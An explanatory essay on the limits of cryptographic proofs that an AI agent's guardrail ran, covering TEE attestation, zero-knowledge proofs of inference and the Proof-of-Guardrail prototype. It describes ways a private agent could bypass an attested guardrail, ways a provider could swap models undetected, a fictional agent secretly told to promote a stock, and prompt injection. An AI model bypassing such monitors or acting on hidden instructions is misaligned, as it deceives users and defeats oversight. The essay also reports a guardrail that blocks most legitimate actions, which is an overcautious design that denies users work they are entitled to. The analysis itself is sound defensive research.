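# What cryptographic proof of guardrail execution leaves unverified in AI agent safety

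## What is proved when a safety check is proved to have run

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan, call software tools and act for a user, for instance by searching the web, sending messages or placing orders. Many agents run as online services. The operator is the person or company that runs the service and controls the machine, the code and the model's standing instructions, while the user sends a request over the network and gets a reply. Operators often add a *guardrail*, which is a program that inspects an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and allows, blocks or changes them. Some guardrails apply fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden commands. Others are language models that label text as safe or unsafe.

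If an operator says that every reply passes through a guardrail before it goes out, a user has almost no way to check, because a harmless reply looks the same whether or not anything inspected it. Published documents help little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found no documented guardrails for 9 of them, no internal safety results for 25 and no information on third-party testing for 23. Twenty-three of the products were fully closed source. Operators also have a commercial reason to keep their agents closed. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's instructions and design are proprietary knowledge, and that an agent that works across many platforms may have no auditor whom everyone trusts.

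An *execution proof* is cryptographic evidence that a particular program ran and produced a particular output. Jin and colleagues built Proof-of-Guardrail, a system that produces such proofs for a chat agent. It lets users check that a named public guardrail ran while the operator keeps the agent private. This is better evidence than an announcement from the operator, but it doesn't establish the guardrail's *adequacy*, meaning whether the guardrail, when it runs as written, prevents the harm its designers want it to prevent.

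### Four statements

Between "the check ran" and "the agent is safe" lie two further statements, and people easily slide over them:

1. This program ran.
2. The program satisfies its specification.
3. The specification captures the intended safety property.
4. The deployed agent is safe.

A *specification* states precisely what a program must do and what it may assume. A very small guardrail is enough to show how the four differ. Suppose an agent answers questions about investments, and its operator wants it never to promise a customer a profit. The guardrail is a word filter that lists only the word "guaranteed", and its specification requires it to withhold any reply that contains the word, in capitals or not.

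A filter meant to block promises of guaranteed returns may fail because its programmer forgot to account for capital letters. If the agent writes "Guaranteed returns of nine per cent", the filter inspects the reply, finds no match and lets it through. An execution proof for that reply would be genuine, even though the program does not satisfy its specification.

If the programmer fixes the comparison, the filter will withhold every reply that contains the listed word. The agent could then write "You cannot lose money on this fund", which does not contain that word. The filter would meet its specification, but the customer would still read a promise of profit. The fault would now be in the specification rather than the code, because the specification did not accurately describe what the operator wanted.

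Finally, the agent can be unsafe even if the specification captures the property the operator had in mind, covering every way of promising a profit, and the program meets it. The filter checks only replies, but the agent can also place orders. It could move a customer's savings into a single risky fund and report this in a message that promises nothing.

A later statement of the four can be true even if an earlier one is false. For example, an agent not inclined to promise profits might be safe without any filter. But arguing from the execution proof to the agent's safety requires all four statements, and the proof establishes only that the program ran. Whether the filter is adequate depends on the next two statements. The filter that missed capitals and the filter with too short a list both ran exactly as written, and both let the harm through.

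### Attestation

One way to produce an execution proof is to use special hardware. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that runs code out of reach of the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Intel, AMD and Arm all have versions, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers one called Nitro Enclaves. An *attestation* is a signed statement from a TEE platform that identifies the program it loaded and often includes data supplied by that program.

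Jin and colleagues describe the procedure for a public program *f* that takes a public input *x* and an optional secret input *s* and produces an output *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). First, the platform loads *f* into the isolated area and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file changes. The attestation reports this hash as the *measurement*, *m*. Next, *f* runs on its inputs, commits to *x* and *r* by computing a second hash, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and passes *d* to the platform. The platform puts *m* and *d* into one document and signs it with a key that the operator cannot reach.

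The user, who has the document, the input and the reply, then checks three things. The signature must trace back through a chain of certificates to a root certificate that the platform's maker has published. The measurement *m* must equal the value the user expects, which anyone can obtain by building the public source code. If the operator had altered the guardrail, *m* would differ. Finally, the hash of the user's copy of the input and reply must equal *d*, which it would not if the operator had altered the reply afterwards.

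The user needs to make all three checks. The validation steps in AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* cover the document's format, certificates and signature, which together establish that the platform issued it. The user must still compare the measurements with expected values, which the builder of an enclave gets as part of the build output, according to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*. A user who stops after checking the signature has learnt only that some program ran in some enclave. AWS's attestation document can also include a nonce, a new number that the user picks for each check so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.

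The platform computes the hash *m* itself, but it takes the hash *d* from the program and signs it without checking it. A program that hashed an invented reply would also get a valid signature. We can believe *d* because *m* identifies the program that ran, and that program's public source code shows that it hashes the real input and output. This argument depends on someone having read that code.

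A measurement also describes the program as it was when loaded. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a successful check is evidence that the remote system "was launched with the approved software state". The strength of that evidence depends on the particular TEE, an up-to-date list of approved software and the vendor's signing infrastructure. Researchers have long wanted to attest how a system behaves while it runs, not only its state at start-up, and *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) recounts a series of proposals for doing so.

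*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the Internet Engineering Task Force's common vocabulary for attestation. It distinguishes trust, a choice somebody makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system that can inform that choice. In its scheme, a verifier can appraise evidence about a device only because it already trusts the maker of the device or of its hardware. Attestation therefore moves the user's trust from the operator to a chip maker or cloud company, which is often worthwhile but does not remove the need for trust.

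### Zero-knowledge proofs

Execution proofs can also rest on mathematics, with no special hardware. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) gives the standard form, in which a prover convinces a verifier that it knows some *w*, which it may keep private, such that *F*(*x*; *w*) = *y*. The function *F* and the values *x* and *y* are public. Such a proof is useful because it is sound and complete. Soundness means that a prover who cheats has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Completeness means that the verifier will accept a true statement if the prover follows the rules.

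Programmers used to rewrite each computation by hand as a system of equations, which was laborious and error-prone. A *zkVM* (zero-knowledge virtual machine) removes that work by producing a zero-knowledge proof that an ordinary program ran on it. The developer writes the program in a language such as Rust, and an ordinary compiler turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the zkVM executes. As the zkVM runs the binary, it fills in a table, the execution trace, with one row per instruction, recording the contents of registers and memory. Polynomial equations relate the rows to one another. For an addition at row *i*, *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) gives the requirement that the result in that row equal the sum of the two source registers, modulo 2³². A prover who changed one sum in the table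 would violate an equation. The prover computes a short proof from a table that satisfies all the equations.

The prover, which for an agent would be the operator, sees the program, the private inputs and every row of the trace. The verifier sees only an identifier of the binary, the public inputs, the outputs that the program made public, and the proof, and it does not rerun the program. An operator could therefore prove that the word filter returned "allow" on some text without revealing the text. To be useful to a customer, the proof would have to identify the text, so the public values would have to include the reply or a hash of it.

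Nobody has to trust a chip maker here, or the prover, even though the prover runs the check and produces the proof. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security tools for zero-knowledge systems, says soundness depends on the equations, the proof system and the verifier; if those are correct, a malicious prover cannot pass off a false claim as proved. The drawback is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Jin and colleagues, who chose attestation, call zero-knowledge proofs prohibitive by comparison for establishing properties of AI models.

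Tan and colleagues emphasise that a zkVM's proof concerns a run of the compiled binary, not the source code. A measurement has the same limit, because it is a hash of what the machine loaded. A person who reads the source and checks the proof is therefore assuming that the compiler translated the source faithfully into the binary.

### Formal verification

Neither technique shows whether the program is any good. A much older tool in computer science, *formal verification*, addresses that question with a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program satisfies a written specification. The specification describes what the program must achieve but leaves open how. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) uses the example of the integer square root, where the result *q* for a number *n* must satisfy *q*² ≤ *n* < (*q* + 1)². This condition determines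 the answer without specifying how to compute it. Once a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, has accepted the proof, the guarantee covers every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried.

"Correct" here means only that the code meets its specification. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an issue of the programming newsletter Computer Things, describes a function called `inc`, short for increment, whose only specification is that it takes an integer and returns an integer. A version that subtracts one is provably correct. Jaeger and Hardin give a more worrying example, a function that must return the first element of a list, with a specification that doesn't cover empty lists. A malicious developer can make it return a secret number when the list is empty and still deliver a valid proof. This matters for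 agents because the party who supplies the evidence about a guardrail may have something to hide.

The assumptions in a specification can also be wrong. A proof that a search procedure finds any item in a list may assume that the list is sorted. If the list is unsorted, the proof is still valid, but the procedure can miss items. Most proofs also depend on a *trusted computing base* (TCB), which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) includes the compiler, the proof-checking tools, the libraries, the operating system and the hardware in the TCB. It also includes the specification, since developers usually check it only by reading it. Even seL4, an operating-system kernel with some of the most extensive proofs in existence, has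 a published list of assumptions about hardware and start-up code.

The *verification boundary*, a term from *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), is the line within the software itself between the code a proof covers and the code the proof assumes is correct. Verified code needs a *shim layer*, unverified code that connects it to the network, disk or operating system. For the word filter, the shim would collect the agent's reply, pass it to the filter and act on the result. If the shim passed on only the first half of a long reply, the theorem about the filter would still be true, but the second half would be sent unchecked.

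### One run and all runs

Attestations and zero-knowledge proofs are evidence about a single event: on this occasion, *f* received *x* and produced *r*. They carry no information about the next reply, which needs an execution proof of its own. A formal proof is about the program in general. If *A* stands for the assumptions and *S* for the required relation between input and output, it establishes that

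for every input *x*, if *A*(*x*) holds, then *S*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) holds.

A proof that *f* satisfies its specification does not show that anyone ran *f*, since the agent may have answered without using the verified filter. The two kinds of evidence can be combined, however. If a user knows that *f* satisfies its specification and has an execution proof that this same *f* turned *x* into *r*, then *S*(*x*, *r*) follows for that reply, provided that *A*(*x*) held. The user would then have the first two of the four statements, but would still need to ask whether *S* was the right requirement and what the agent did that the filter did not check.

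Verified software is a good place to look for what an execution proof leaves out. Its proofs are stronger because they rule out mistakes in the program on all inputs, whereas an execution proof would certify a run of the program even if it contained a mistake. Jaeger and Hardin conclude that an attack on a proven system has to contradict one of the hypotheses behind the proof. So when verified software fails, the cause should lie in the specification, the assumptions or code the proof doesn't cover, and an execution proof doesn't secure any of these either.

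Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in verified distributed systems, and Kobeissi found bugs in verified cryptographic libraries. Bhargavan, who builds such software, reports a similar pattern. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), written for the verified-cryptography company Cryspen, Bhargavan writes that proofs eliminate whole classes of bugs, but that over a decade of projects the remaining ones have repeatedly turned up in unverified wrappers and connecting code.

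The comparison is probably too favourable to guardrails. Mathematicians can write down a specification for a sorting routine or a cipher. But many guardrails have to recognise dangerous advice or misleading claims, and Computer Things notes that properties involving human concepts are often the ones nobody can express formally. If a guardrail is itself a language model, one could specify that it must return whatever label its trained parameters yield, and a correct implementation would satisfy that trivially. The only remaining doubt would be whether those labels have much to do with safety.

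## Proof-of-Guardrail: an attested safety check for a chat agent

Jin and colleagues at Sahara AI and the University of Southern California released their paper in March 2026 and presented it at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. They set out to solve the problem of false advertising. In their setup, a developer owns and operates a private agent *A* and tells users that every reply passes through a public guardrail *g*. The developer may have skipped, altered or misconfigured *g*, either dishonestly or by mistake.

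Jin and colleagues' project page describes a fictional agent, ALICE Finance Copilot, which a company called ALICE advertises as neutral and fact-checked. But the fact-checking guardrail is off, and the agent has hidden instructions to recommend ALICE stock, exaggerating if necessary. A user who asks about the stock reads that analysts project tenfold returns within a year.

Proof-of-Guardrail keeps *A* secret from users, but it does not hide the conversation from the developer, who usually controls the account through which the user and the agent talk.

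### A public wrapper around a private agent

Keeping *A* secret makes it hard to prove that *g* ran. If the developer put the whole agent in a TEE and published its measurement, the user would have a hash of code that no outsider could read. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that an agent with proprietary code can prove that something ran correctly, but attestation alone cannot show that the code has any property the user cares about unless the developer reveals the code.

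Jin and colleagues therefore measure only part of the system. A public wrapper program *f* contains *g* and its configuration. The TEE loads *f* and computes the measurement *m* before *f* receives the private agent *A* as its secret input. As a result, *m* reveals nothing about *A*, and anyone can compute the expected *m* by building the public source. The wrapper then sits between the agent and the outside world. It passes each user message *x* to *A*, applies *g* to the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs, and releases a reply *r* with a new attestation that contains *m* and *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).

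The prototype uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run many kinds of tools and talk to people on messaging platforms. *f* is a complete enclave image, with a small Linux kernel, software libraries and a start-up script. The script isolates the network, registers the guardrail and launches OpenClaw. It also starts a local server inside the enclave and makes it the only language model available to OpenClaw. The server forwards each request over the internet to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and applies *g* to both requests and replies. It waits for a complete reply before releasing any of it, which simplifies checking.

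### One message, from question to verification

The paper's appendix records an exchange on the messaging app Telegram. A user with $20,000 in savings asks whether to put all of it into a newly launched token that might rise tenfold, and asks the agent to attest its answer. OpenClaw sends the question to the local server, the guardrail inspects it, and GPT-5.1 writes a reply that advises against the purchase. The agent then sends the text of the reply to an attestation server, which is also inside the enclave. The guardrail has inspected this text too, because the model produced it through the guarded local server. The attestation server hashes the text and obtains a signed document from Nitro, the AWS system that runs the enclave.

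In the chat, the user sees the advice followed by a short summary that includes the line "tee_verified: true". Any bot could print that line, so it is not evidence. The evidence is in the full attestation document, which the user can request with a special command. The local server inserts the document into the chat directly, so no language model writes any part of it.

The user can now make the three checks offline. A valid signature rules out a document that the developer made up or edited.

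AWS provides the measurement as several hashes, called platform configuration registers (PCRs). PCR0 covers the whole enclave image, PCR1 the kernel and start-up files, and PCR2 the applications. Users following the project page's instructions compare PCR2 with its expected value. A match rules out a missing or altered guardrail, including any change to the settings that ship with it. The comparison also detects an enclave in debug mode, because its PCRs are all zeros. PCR2 does not cover the kernel, so checking the whole image requires comparing PCR0 as well.

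The assurance a user gets depends on where the expected value comes from. The project page lets users compute it from the developer's released enclave image or reproduce it from the source code. A user who relies on the released image learns that the enclave is running that image, but not that the image matches the published source. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which uses TEEs to secure the routers that carry requests to language models, a measurement identifies known-good code only if it traces back to audited source code that others can rebuild into the same file.

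The last check, on *d*, rules out a reply that the developer changed after the enclave signed for it. In the Telegram version, *d* is Hash(*r*) instead of Hash(*x*, *r*), which the general design allows when nobody needs to tie the reply to the question. Leaving out *x* does little harm for the investment advice, because the reply names the token and the sum. An attested reply that consisted only of "Yes, that is safe" would mean little, because the document would not show what the user had asked.

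The Telegram version also drops the rule of one attestation per message. The agent requests an attestation when the user asks for one, or on its own initiative when a question seems serious. Other replies come without proof, so the user has to take the developer's word for them.

### Tests and costs

To test whether the system detects tampering, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the attestation document 100 times and the reply shown to the user 100 times. Verification failed every time. The altered code produced a different measurement, the altered document had an invalid signature, and the altered reply no longer matched its hash.

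These results show little more than that the parts were connected correctly, since a sound hash function and signature scheme all but guarantee the outcome. None of the 210 trials tested whether the guardrail would stop a harmful reply. Sahara AI's announcement of the work, *Every AI Company Says Their Agents Are Safe*, has a heading that begins "Every simulated attack was caught". That is accurate, but a reader could easily think the attacks targeted the agent's safety, when they all targeted the proof.

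The timing tests covered two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a language model with 8 billion parameters that labels text as safe or unsafe. It was timed on examples from ToxicChat, a dataset for detecting toxic conversations. Loki is an open-source fact-checker that extracts the factual claims from a reply and searches the web for evidence about each. It was timed on questions from the FacTool-KBQA dataset. The table gives mean times in milliseconds.

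| Step | With Proof-of-Guardrail | Without a TEE | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check (ToxicChat) | 547 | 421 | 29.7% |
| Writing the reply (ToxicChat) | 2,828 | 2,050 | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check (FacTool-KBQA) | 20,408 | 15,964 | 27.8% |
| Writing the reply (FacTool-KBQA) | 2,408 | 1,930 | 24.8% |

The delay comes from encryption and from the network proxies inside the enclave. Producing an attestation takes another 98 milliseconds, and the user can verify it in about 5 milliseconds. The paper gives the average overhead as 34%, which matches the two ToxicChat rows, but the average across all four rows is about 30%. The individual percentages are rough because the times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,663 milliseconds for ToxicChat replies in the enclave.

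Chat users would probably tolerate these delays. With Loki, a reply takes about 23 seconds in a TEE, compared with about 18 outside one, and most of that time is spent on the fact check, which users would wait for anyway.

The machine is a bigger expense. The enclave ran on an AWS server that costs $0.192 an hour, whereas OpenClaw can run without a TEE on one that costs $0.0104. That is 18.5 times as much, or roughly $138 a month against $7.50. The enclave needs a larger machine because it keeps the guardrail's entire software environment, including the kernel, in memory. The expense is small for a business but might deter somebody who runs a free bot as a hobby, and Proof-of-Guardrail expects a growing share of public agents to come from a "long tail" of such small developers. It argues that in a market with little trust, a proof may attract enough users to pay for itself, but it offers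 no evidence about what users would do.

### What the proof takes on trust

Users have to trust AWS because its Nitro hypervisor, the software that keeps the enclave separate from the rest of the server, generates the attestation document. The guarantee fails if the hypervisor measures the program wrongly or leaks its signing key. AWS is a new party to trust for users who have no other dealings with it, although Jin and colleagues argue that it adds none because the developer already deploys there. A large cloud company has little reason to help a particular developer lie about a bot's guardrail. The hardware beneath a TEE can also have defects, and researchers have extracted secrets from some TEEs by physically attacking the machine's memory.

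A more immediate gap is that the attestation in the experiments covered the code that called Llama Guard but not the model itself, which ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent the text to OpenRouter, an outside service that gives programs access to many language models, and acted on the label it returned. If OpenRouter, or a company behind it, had used a smaller model or a different version, *m* and *d* would have been the same.

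*Proof-of-Guardrail* acknowledges that the verifier must decide whether to trust the outside services that the wrapper calls. It notes that the public code specifies which services these are and what the wrapper sends them, and that encryption and certificate checks can establish that the wrapper reached the genuine service. These checks do not establish which model the service ran. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested ways to detect a provider that substitutes one model for another. Statistical tests lost much of their power when the provider substituted only some of the time, and a provider could defeat tests that rely on known prompts by recognising those prompts. The study found no software method that works reliably against a determined provider, and concluded that TEEs were the most robust answer, provided that the measurements cover the model's weights and the software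 that runs them. The attested wrapper in Proof-of-Guardrail faces the same problem as any other customer of such a service.

*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, describes one way to narrow this gap. While a TEE attests to the code, a protocol called SVIP turns a model's internal states into a signal that identifies which model produced a given output.

The measurement also leaves out the agent so that the agent can stay secret. In the attested version of the ALICE example, the wrapper adds a directive for the model to be factual and balanced and to recommend a licensed adviser. A user can find that directive in the public code and know that the model received it. But the model also received the developer's private instructions, and the attestation contains no information about them. They could still include a directive to promote ALICE stock, in which case the user's protection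 would depend on how the model weighed the conflicting instructions and whether the fact-checker flagged the result.

An unmeasured agent can also endanger the wrapper. If a flaw in *f* lets *A* execute arbitrary commands inside the enclave, *A* might bypass the guardrail without changing *m*, which the platform computed at start-up. In *ClawGuard*, a post introducing the prototype, Jin offers "strong assurance" only on the assumption that no such command execution occurs. This is a demanding assumption for OpenClaw, which people use because it can execute commands. Jin calls the system a research prototype and lists stronger limits on execution as future work.

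The guardrail has to be public for users to recognise its measurement, so a hostile developer can study it for weaknesses and still produce valid proofs. The paper's accuracy figures show that the guardrails also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them.

Sahara AI acknowledges much of this and says the system does not prove safety. It argues that the system eliminates the "easiest and most common" failures, in which developers skip a guardrail, swap it or merely claim to have one. That is fair for any reply that comes with a valid proof. The company also argues that the problem left over, attacks on a guardrail that is really running, is "much narrower", which is too optimistic. Ordinary mistakes by the guardrail, flaws in the wrapper and an unverified model behind an outside service also remain, and none of them requires a clever attacker. The company gives no figures on how often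 agents fail for each reason, so readers can't tell from this work whether the remaining problem is narrow.

### The authors' remedies

To protect the wrapper, Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the late-loaded agent to "non-executable prompt artifacts". The developer would supply only text, such as instructions for the model, and all the code that runs would belong to the measured program. This would remove the most direct way for a private agent to interfere with the guardrail. However, someone still has to find and fix the vulnerabilities in the measured program, which includes a Linux kernel and a large open-source agent. The private instructions can also still have the model call tools or steer it towards misleading advice. Developers whose proprietary work is code rather than prompts would have to publish it or do without the proof.

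*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a different approach that would let the code stay private. A language model inside a TEE reads the secret code, looks for known vulnerabilities, unsafe dependencies and backdoors, and produces a score. The attestation ties the score to the hash of the code, so users who later see that hash know which audit applies. But they would be relying on a language model's judgement of the code instead of a human's.

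Proof-of-Guardrail says that users should demand proofs of a "best-practice" guardrail and wrapper, which a community of researchers would identify through shared benchmarks and adversarial testing. In its account, most casual users would rely on that community's judgement instead of assessing the code themselves. This seems the right division of labour, and the community could also publish one well-examined expected measurement for everyone to use. But the paper does not establish such a community process. Someone would have to decide who belongs to the community, how quickly it withdraws approval when researchers find a weakness, and what counts as good practice for a medical agent versus a shopping agent. Hostile developers would also have more reason to study an approved guardrail than any other.

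### Proving an audit instead

A user might care more about how the model behaves than about whether a filter ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives evidence of the model's behavior. An auditor and a regulator agree on a test, consisting of audit code and a dataset. The auditor sends the test to a TEE and the model's developer sends the weights, both encrypted so that neither party sees the other's secrets. The TEE runs the test and produces a score, along with an attestation that ties the score to hashes of the model, code and dataset. A public log stores the attestation. When a user later sends a prompt, the TEE checks that the model it has loaded has the same hash as the audited one. It then returns the reply with an attestation that links the model, prompt, reply and score.

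The user learns that this reply came from a model that scored *R* on that test. The attestation covers the model's weights, which Proof-of-Guardrail leaves to outside services. But nothing inspects the reply itself, and the score describes behaviour over a whole test. The prototype's model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, gave toxic output in 2.4% of cases on ToxicChat. An attestation of that figure would still be accurate if the user's reply were toxic. The user also has to trust the auditor and regulator to have chosen a good test, because the dataset stays secret to prevent cheating. Jin and colleagues consider Proof-of-Guardrail more flexible because a developer can adopt a guardrail that others have already validated without repeating a full audit.

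Running the model inside the TEE was expensive in 2025. Schnabl and colleagues also used Nitro Enclaves, where the model ran on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. A graphics processor (GPU) outside the enclave produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000. The researchers expected TEEs with GPUs to cut most of the extra cost.

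### Proving the model's computation

A zero-knowledge proof can also cover inference, the computation that turns a model's input into an output. In *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), the provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The system proves each layer's computation separately and links the proofs by hashes, so that each layer's output must be the next layer's input. If every proof verifies, the committed model produced the given output from the given input.

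Wang explicitly leaves attacks on the model itself out of scope, including inputs designed to fool it. The method is also slow. Wang projects that a proof for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, would take about 14 minutes if the layers were proved one at a time, or about 2 minutes with 12 GPUs working in parallel. Wang does not propose the method for live conversation.

Jin and colleagues reasonably called such proofs prohibitive, but the cost has since fallen a long way. In *Sable*, published in November, Solberg (2026) proved a run of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU, for about 6 cents. Checking the proof took 19 seconds. Llama Guard 3 is a quarter of that size and usually reads much shorter text, so proving its verdict on a chat message might take well under half a minute.

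Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and enough of them would leak the weights of a closed model, though that matters little for a guardrail whose weights are already public. A bigger problem is that Sable proves a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, rather than the ordinary version, whose rounding can vary from machine to machine. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions agree on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. To prove a guardrail's verdicts with Sable, an operator would have to run the whole-number version, and someone would have to measure its accuracy again.

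Solberg compares Sable with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does keep the weights secret and handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters. By default, each FlashProve proof checks one token. Its developers used Lean, a proof assistant, to prove that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge, but they only tested the code that implements it and did not formally verify it.

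A proof of inference would close the gap that OpenRouter leaves in Proof-of-Guardrail by showing that Llama Guard, and no other model, labeled a particular text "safe". It would not show that the agent's software withheld replies labeled "unsafe". The attested wrapper is meant to show that, so the two kinds of evidence would work well together.

### Later systems

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, cites Jin and colleagues for the point that proving that a guardrail ran does not prove safety. Koch suggests judging evidence about an agent by its completeness, meaning whether an outsider can later work out which policy applied, whether the guardrail ran, and which person or service was responsible for the decision. Proof-of-Guardrail does well at showing that the guardrail ran. But its commitment covers only the message and the reply, so the attestation document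 doesn't record what the guardrail decided along the way, such as whether it blocked an earlier draft or a tool call.

KNOX, a system from October 2026, keeps such a record. Duddu, Caulfield and He (*KNOX*, 2026) designed it for regulators who want to test agents before release. A planning model first turns the user's request into a list of expected tool calls and permissions. An attested monitor compares each action with this list before the agent carries it out, and writes the action and the verdict into a log. Hashes link the entries, so a verifier can tell if anyone has removed or reordered them. The agent's models run inside TEEs that include a GPU, so the verdict doesn't depend on an outside service. The monitor and its attestations add less than 1% to the running time of an agent already inside a TEE.

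KNOX's monitor covers the calls that an agent makes to its tools, but not what a compromised tool does once it is running. In a set of 100 test cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of unauthorised system calls, which are requests to the operating system for things like files or network access. Restrictions in the operating system stopped the rest. *Attestation is All You Need*, published in November, proposes a system called AEGIS that would also check an agent's behaviour rather than its code. It would attest whether the agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised task, and would look for suspicious patterns across several agents on the same computing cluster.

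Some of KNOX's checks are exact comparisons, such as whether a tool call matches the one on the list. But KNOX uses a language model as a judge of whether a disclosure complies with privacy law, and Duddu and colleagues write that the judge's accuracy is "measured empirically rather than proven". Verifiers can confirm the judge's hash, but then have to test the judge on their own examples.

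## Whether the guardrail that ran is good enough

Jin and colleagues measured how often their two guardrails were right and reported precision and recall for each label. *Precision* is the share of items given a label that were correctly labeled, and *recall* is the share of items that should have the label that received it. If a guardrail labels ten replies unsafe and six of them really are, its precision on unsafe replies is 0.6. If there were twelve unsafe replies in all, its recall is 0.5.

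| Guardrail | Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safe | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Loki | Non-factual | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Loki | Factual | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Llama Guard missed nearly half of the unsafe items in ToxicChat, and about four in ten of its warnings were false.

### A thousand messages

These four figures for Llama Guard are enough to work out how much of the test data was unsafe. If that share is *u*, Llama Guard correctly flagged 0.54*u* of all items. Correct flags made up 0.59 of all flags, so false flags came to 0.54*u* × 0.41/0.59, or about 0.375*u*. Llama Guard flagged 11% of the safe items, so false flags also equal 0.11(1 − *u*). Setting the two expressions equal gives *u* ≈ 0.227.

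The table shows what would happen to 1,000 items if an operator withheld everything that Llama Guard labels unsafe. The first column uses the test's share of unsafe items, and the second uses a share of 1%, which may be closer to the traffic of an ordinary business. The table is only an illustration, and the second column assumes that the error rates stay the same when unsafe items become rare. They might not, because an investment agent's unsafe messages may be easier or harder to recognise than those in ToxicChat.

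| Of 1,000 items | 22.7% unsafe | 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 227 | 10 |
| Unsafe and withheld | 123 | 5 |
| Unsafe and released | 104 | 5 |
| Safe but withheld | 85 | 109 |
| Released in total | 792 | 886 |
| Unsafe share of released items | 13% | 0.5% |

All 104 unsafe items that got through in the first case could carry valid execution proofs, because Llama Guard did run on each of them.

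When 1% of items are unsafe, the guardrail still halves the share of unsafe material that reaches users. But the operator would withhold 109 harmless items to stop 5 unsafe ones, so only about one alarm in 21 would be correct. A business that loses a tenth of its ordinary replies this way has a strong reason to loosen the guardrail or make it issue warnings instead of withholding replies.

The same calculation for Loki implies that about 54% of its test items were non-factual. Loki caught four-fifths of those, much better than Llama Guard did, but it also rejected 39% of the true items. About a quarter of what it passed as factual was false.

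### Newer guardrails and tool calls

Meta released Llama Guard 3 in July 2024, and guardrails for chat have improved since. Researchers often combine precision *P* and recall *R* into the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Llama Guard's F1 score for unsafe items in Jin and colleagues' test was 0.56. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives a score of 0.75 on ToxicChat for a version of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Llama Guard's size. The two tests may have used the dataset differently, but the gap is large.

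An agent's tool calls are harder to judge than its messages. Pham and colleagues tested guardrails on three benchmarks that differ from ordinary chat. ATBench contains long records of agents at work, called trajectories. In PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, the guardrail receives a written policy and must decide whether some behaviour violates it. The table gives F1 scores for some of the models.

| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
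|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard (4B) | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| UniGuard (0.6B) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

The ranking changes from one column to the next. PolicyGuard is the best of these models at the task its designers built it for and the worst on agent trajectories. Pham and colleagues trained UniGuard on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten as a prompt, a reply, a conversation and an agent's record. UniGuard is not very weak in any column, but it doesn't come first in any either.

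Even the good scores on ATBench are less impressive than they look. Roughly half of its trajectories appear to be unsafe, judging from the accuracy figures in *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), and a guardrail that flagged everything would then score about 65. *StepGuard* also reports accuracy separately for safe and unsafe actions, which shows when a guardrail flags too much. AgentDoG recognised 98.8% of unsafe actions but only 26.5% of safe ones. An operator who used it to block tool calls would stop most of the agent's legitimate work.

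Zheng and colleagues also tested the guardrails on single tool calls before the agent makes them, when a guardrail could still prevent harm. On a benchmark made up mostly of harmful requests from users, Llama Guard 3 had an accuracy of 82%, compared with 69% for GPT-5.4, a general model from March 2026. Another benchmark tests prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in a web page or document that the agent will read. Llama Guard's accuracy there was still 73%, but its F1 score was only 26, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard's was zero. Most calls in that test were safe, so a guardrail could be right most of the time and still catch few of the unsafe ones.

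The drop probably occurs because these guardrails look for harmful text. A call that sends money to the wrong account contains none, so a guardrail can recognise the problem only by comparing the call with the user's request. *ToolSafe* (2026), which introduced the single-call benchmarks, describes the same drop for most guardrails. It also reports that many guardrails made the opposite mistake, flagging harmless calls simply because a planted instruction appeared earlier in the record.

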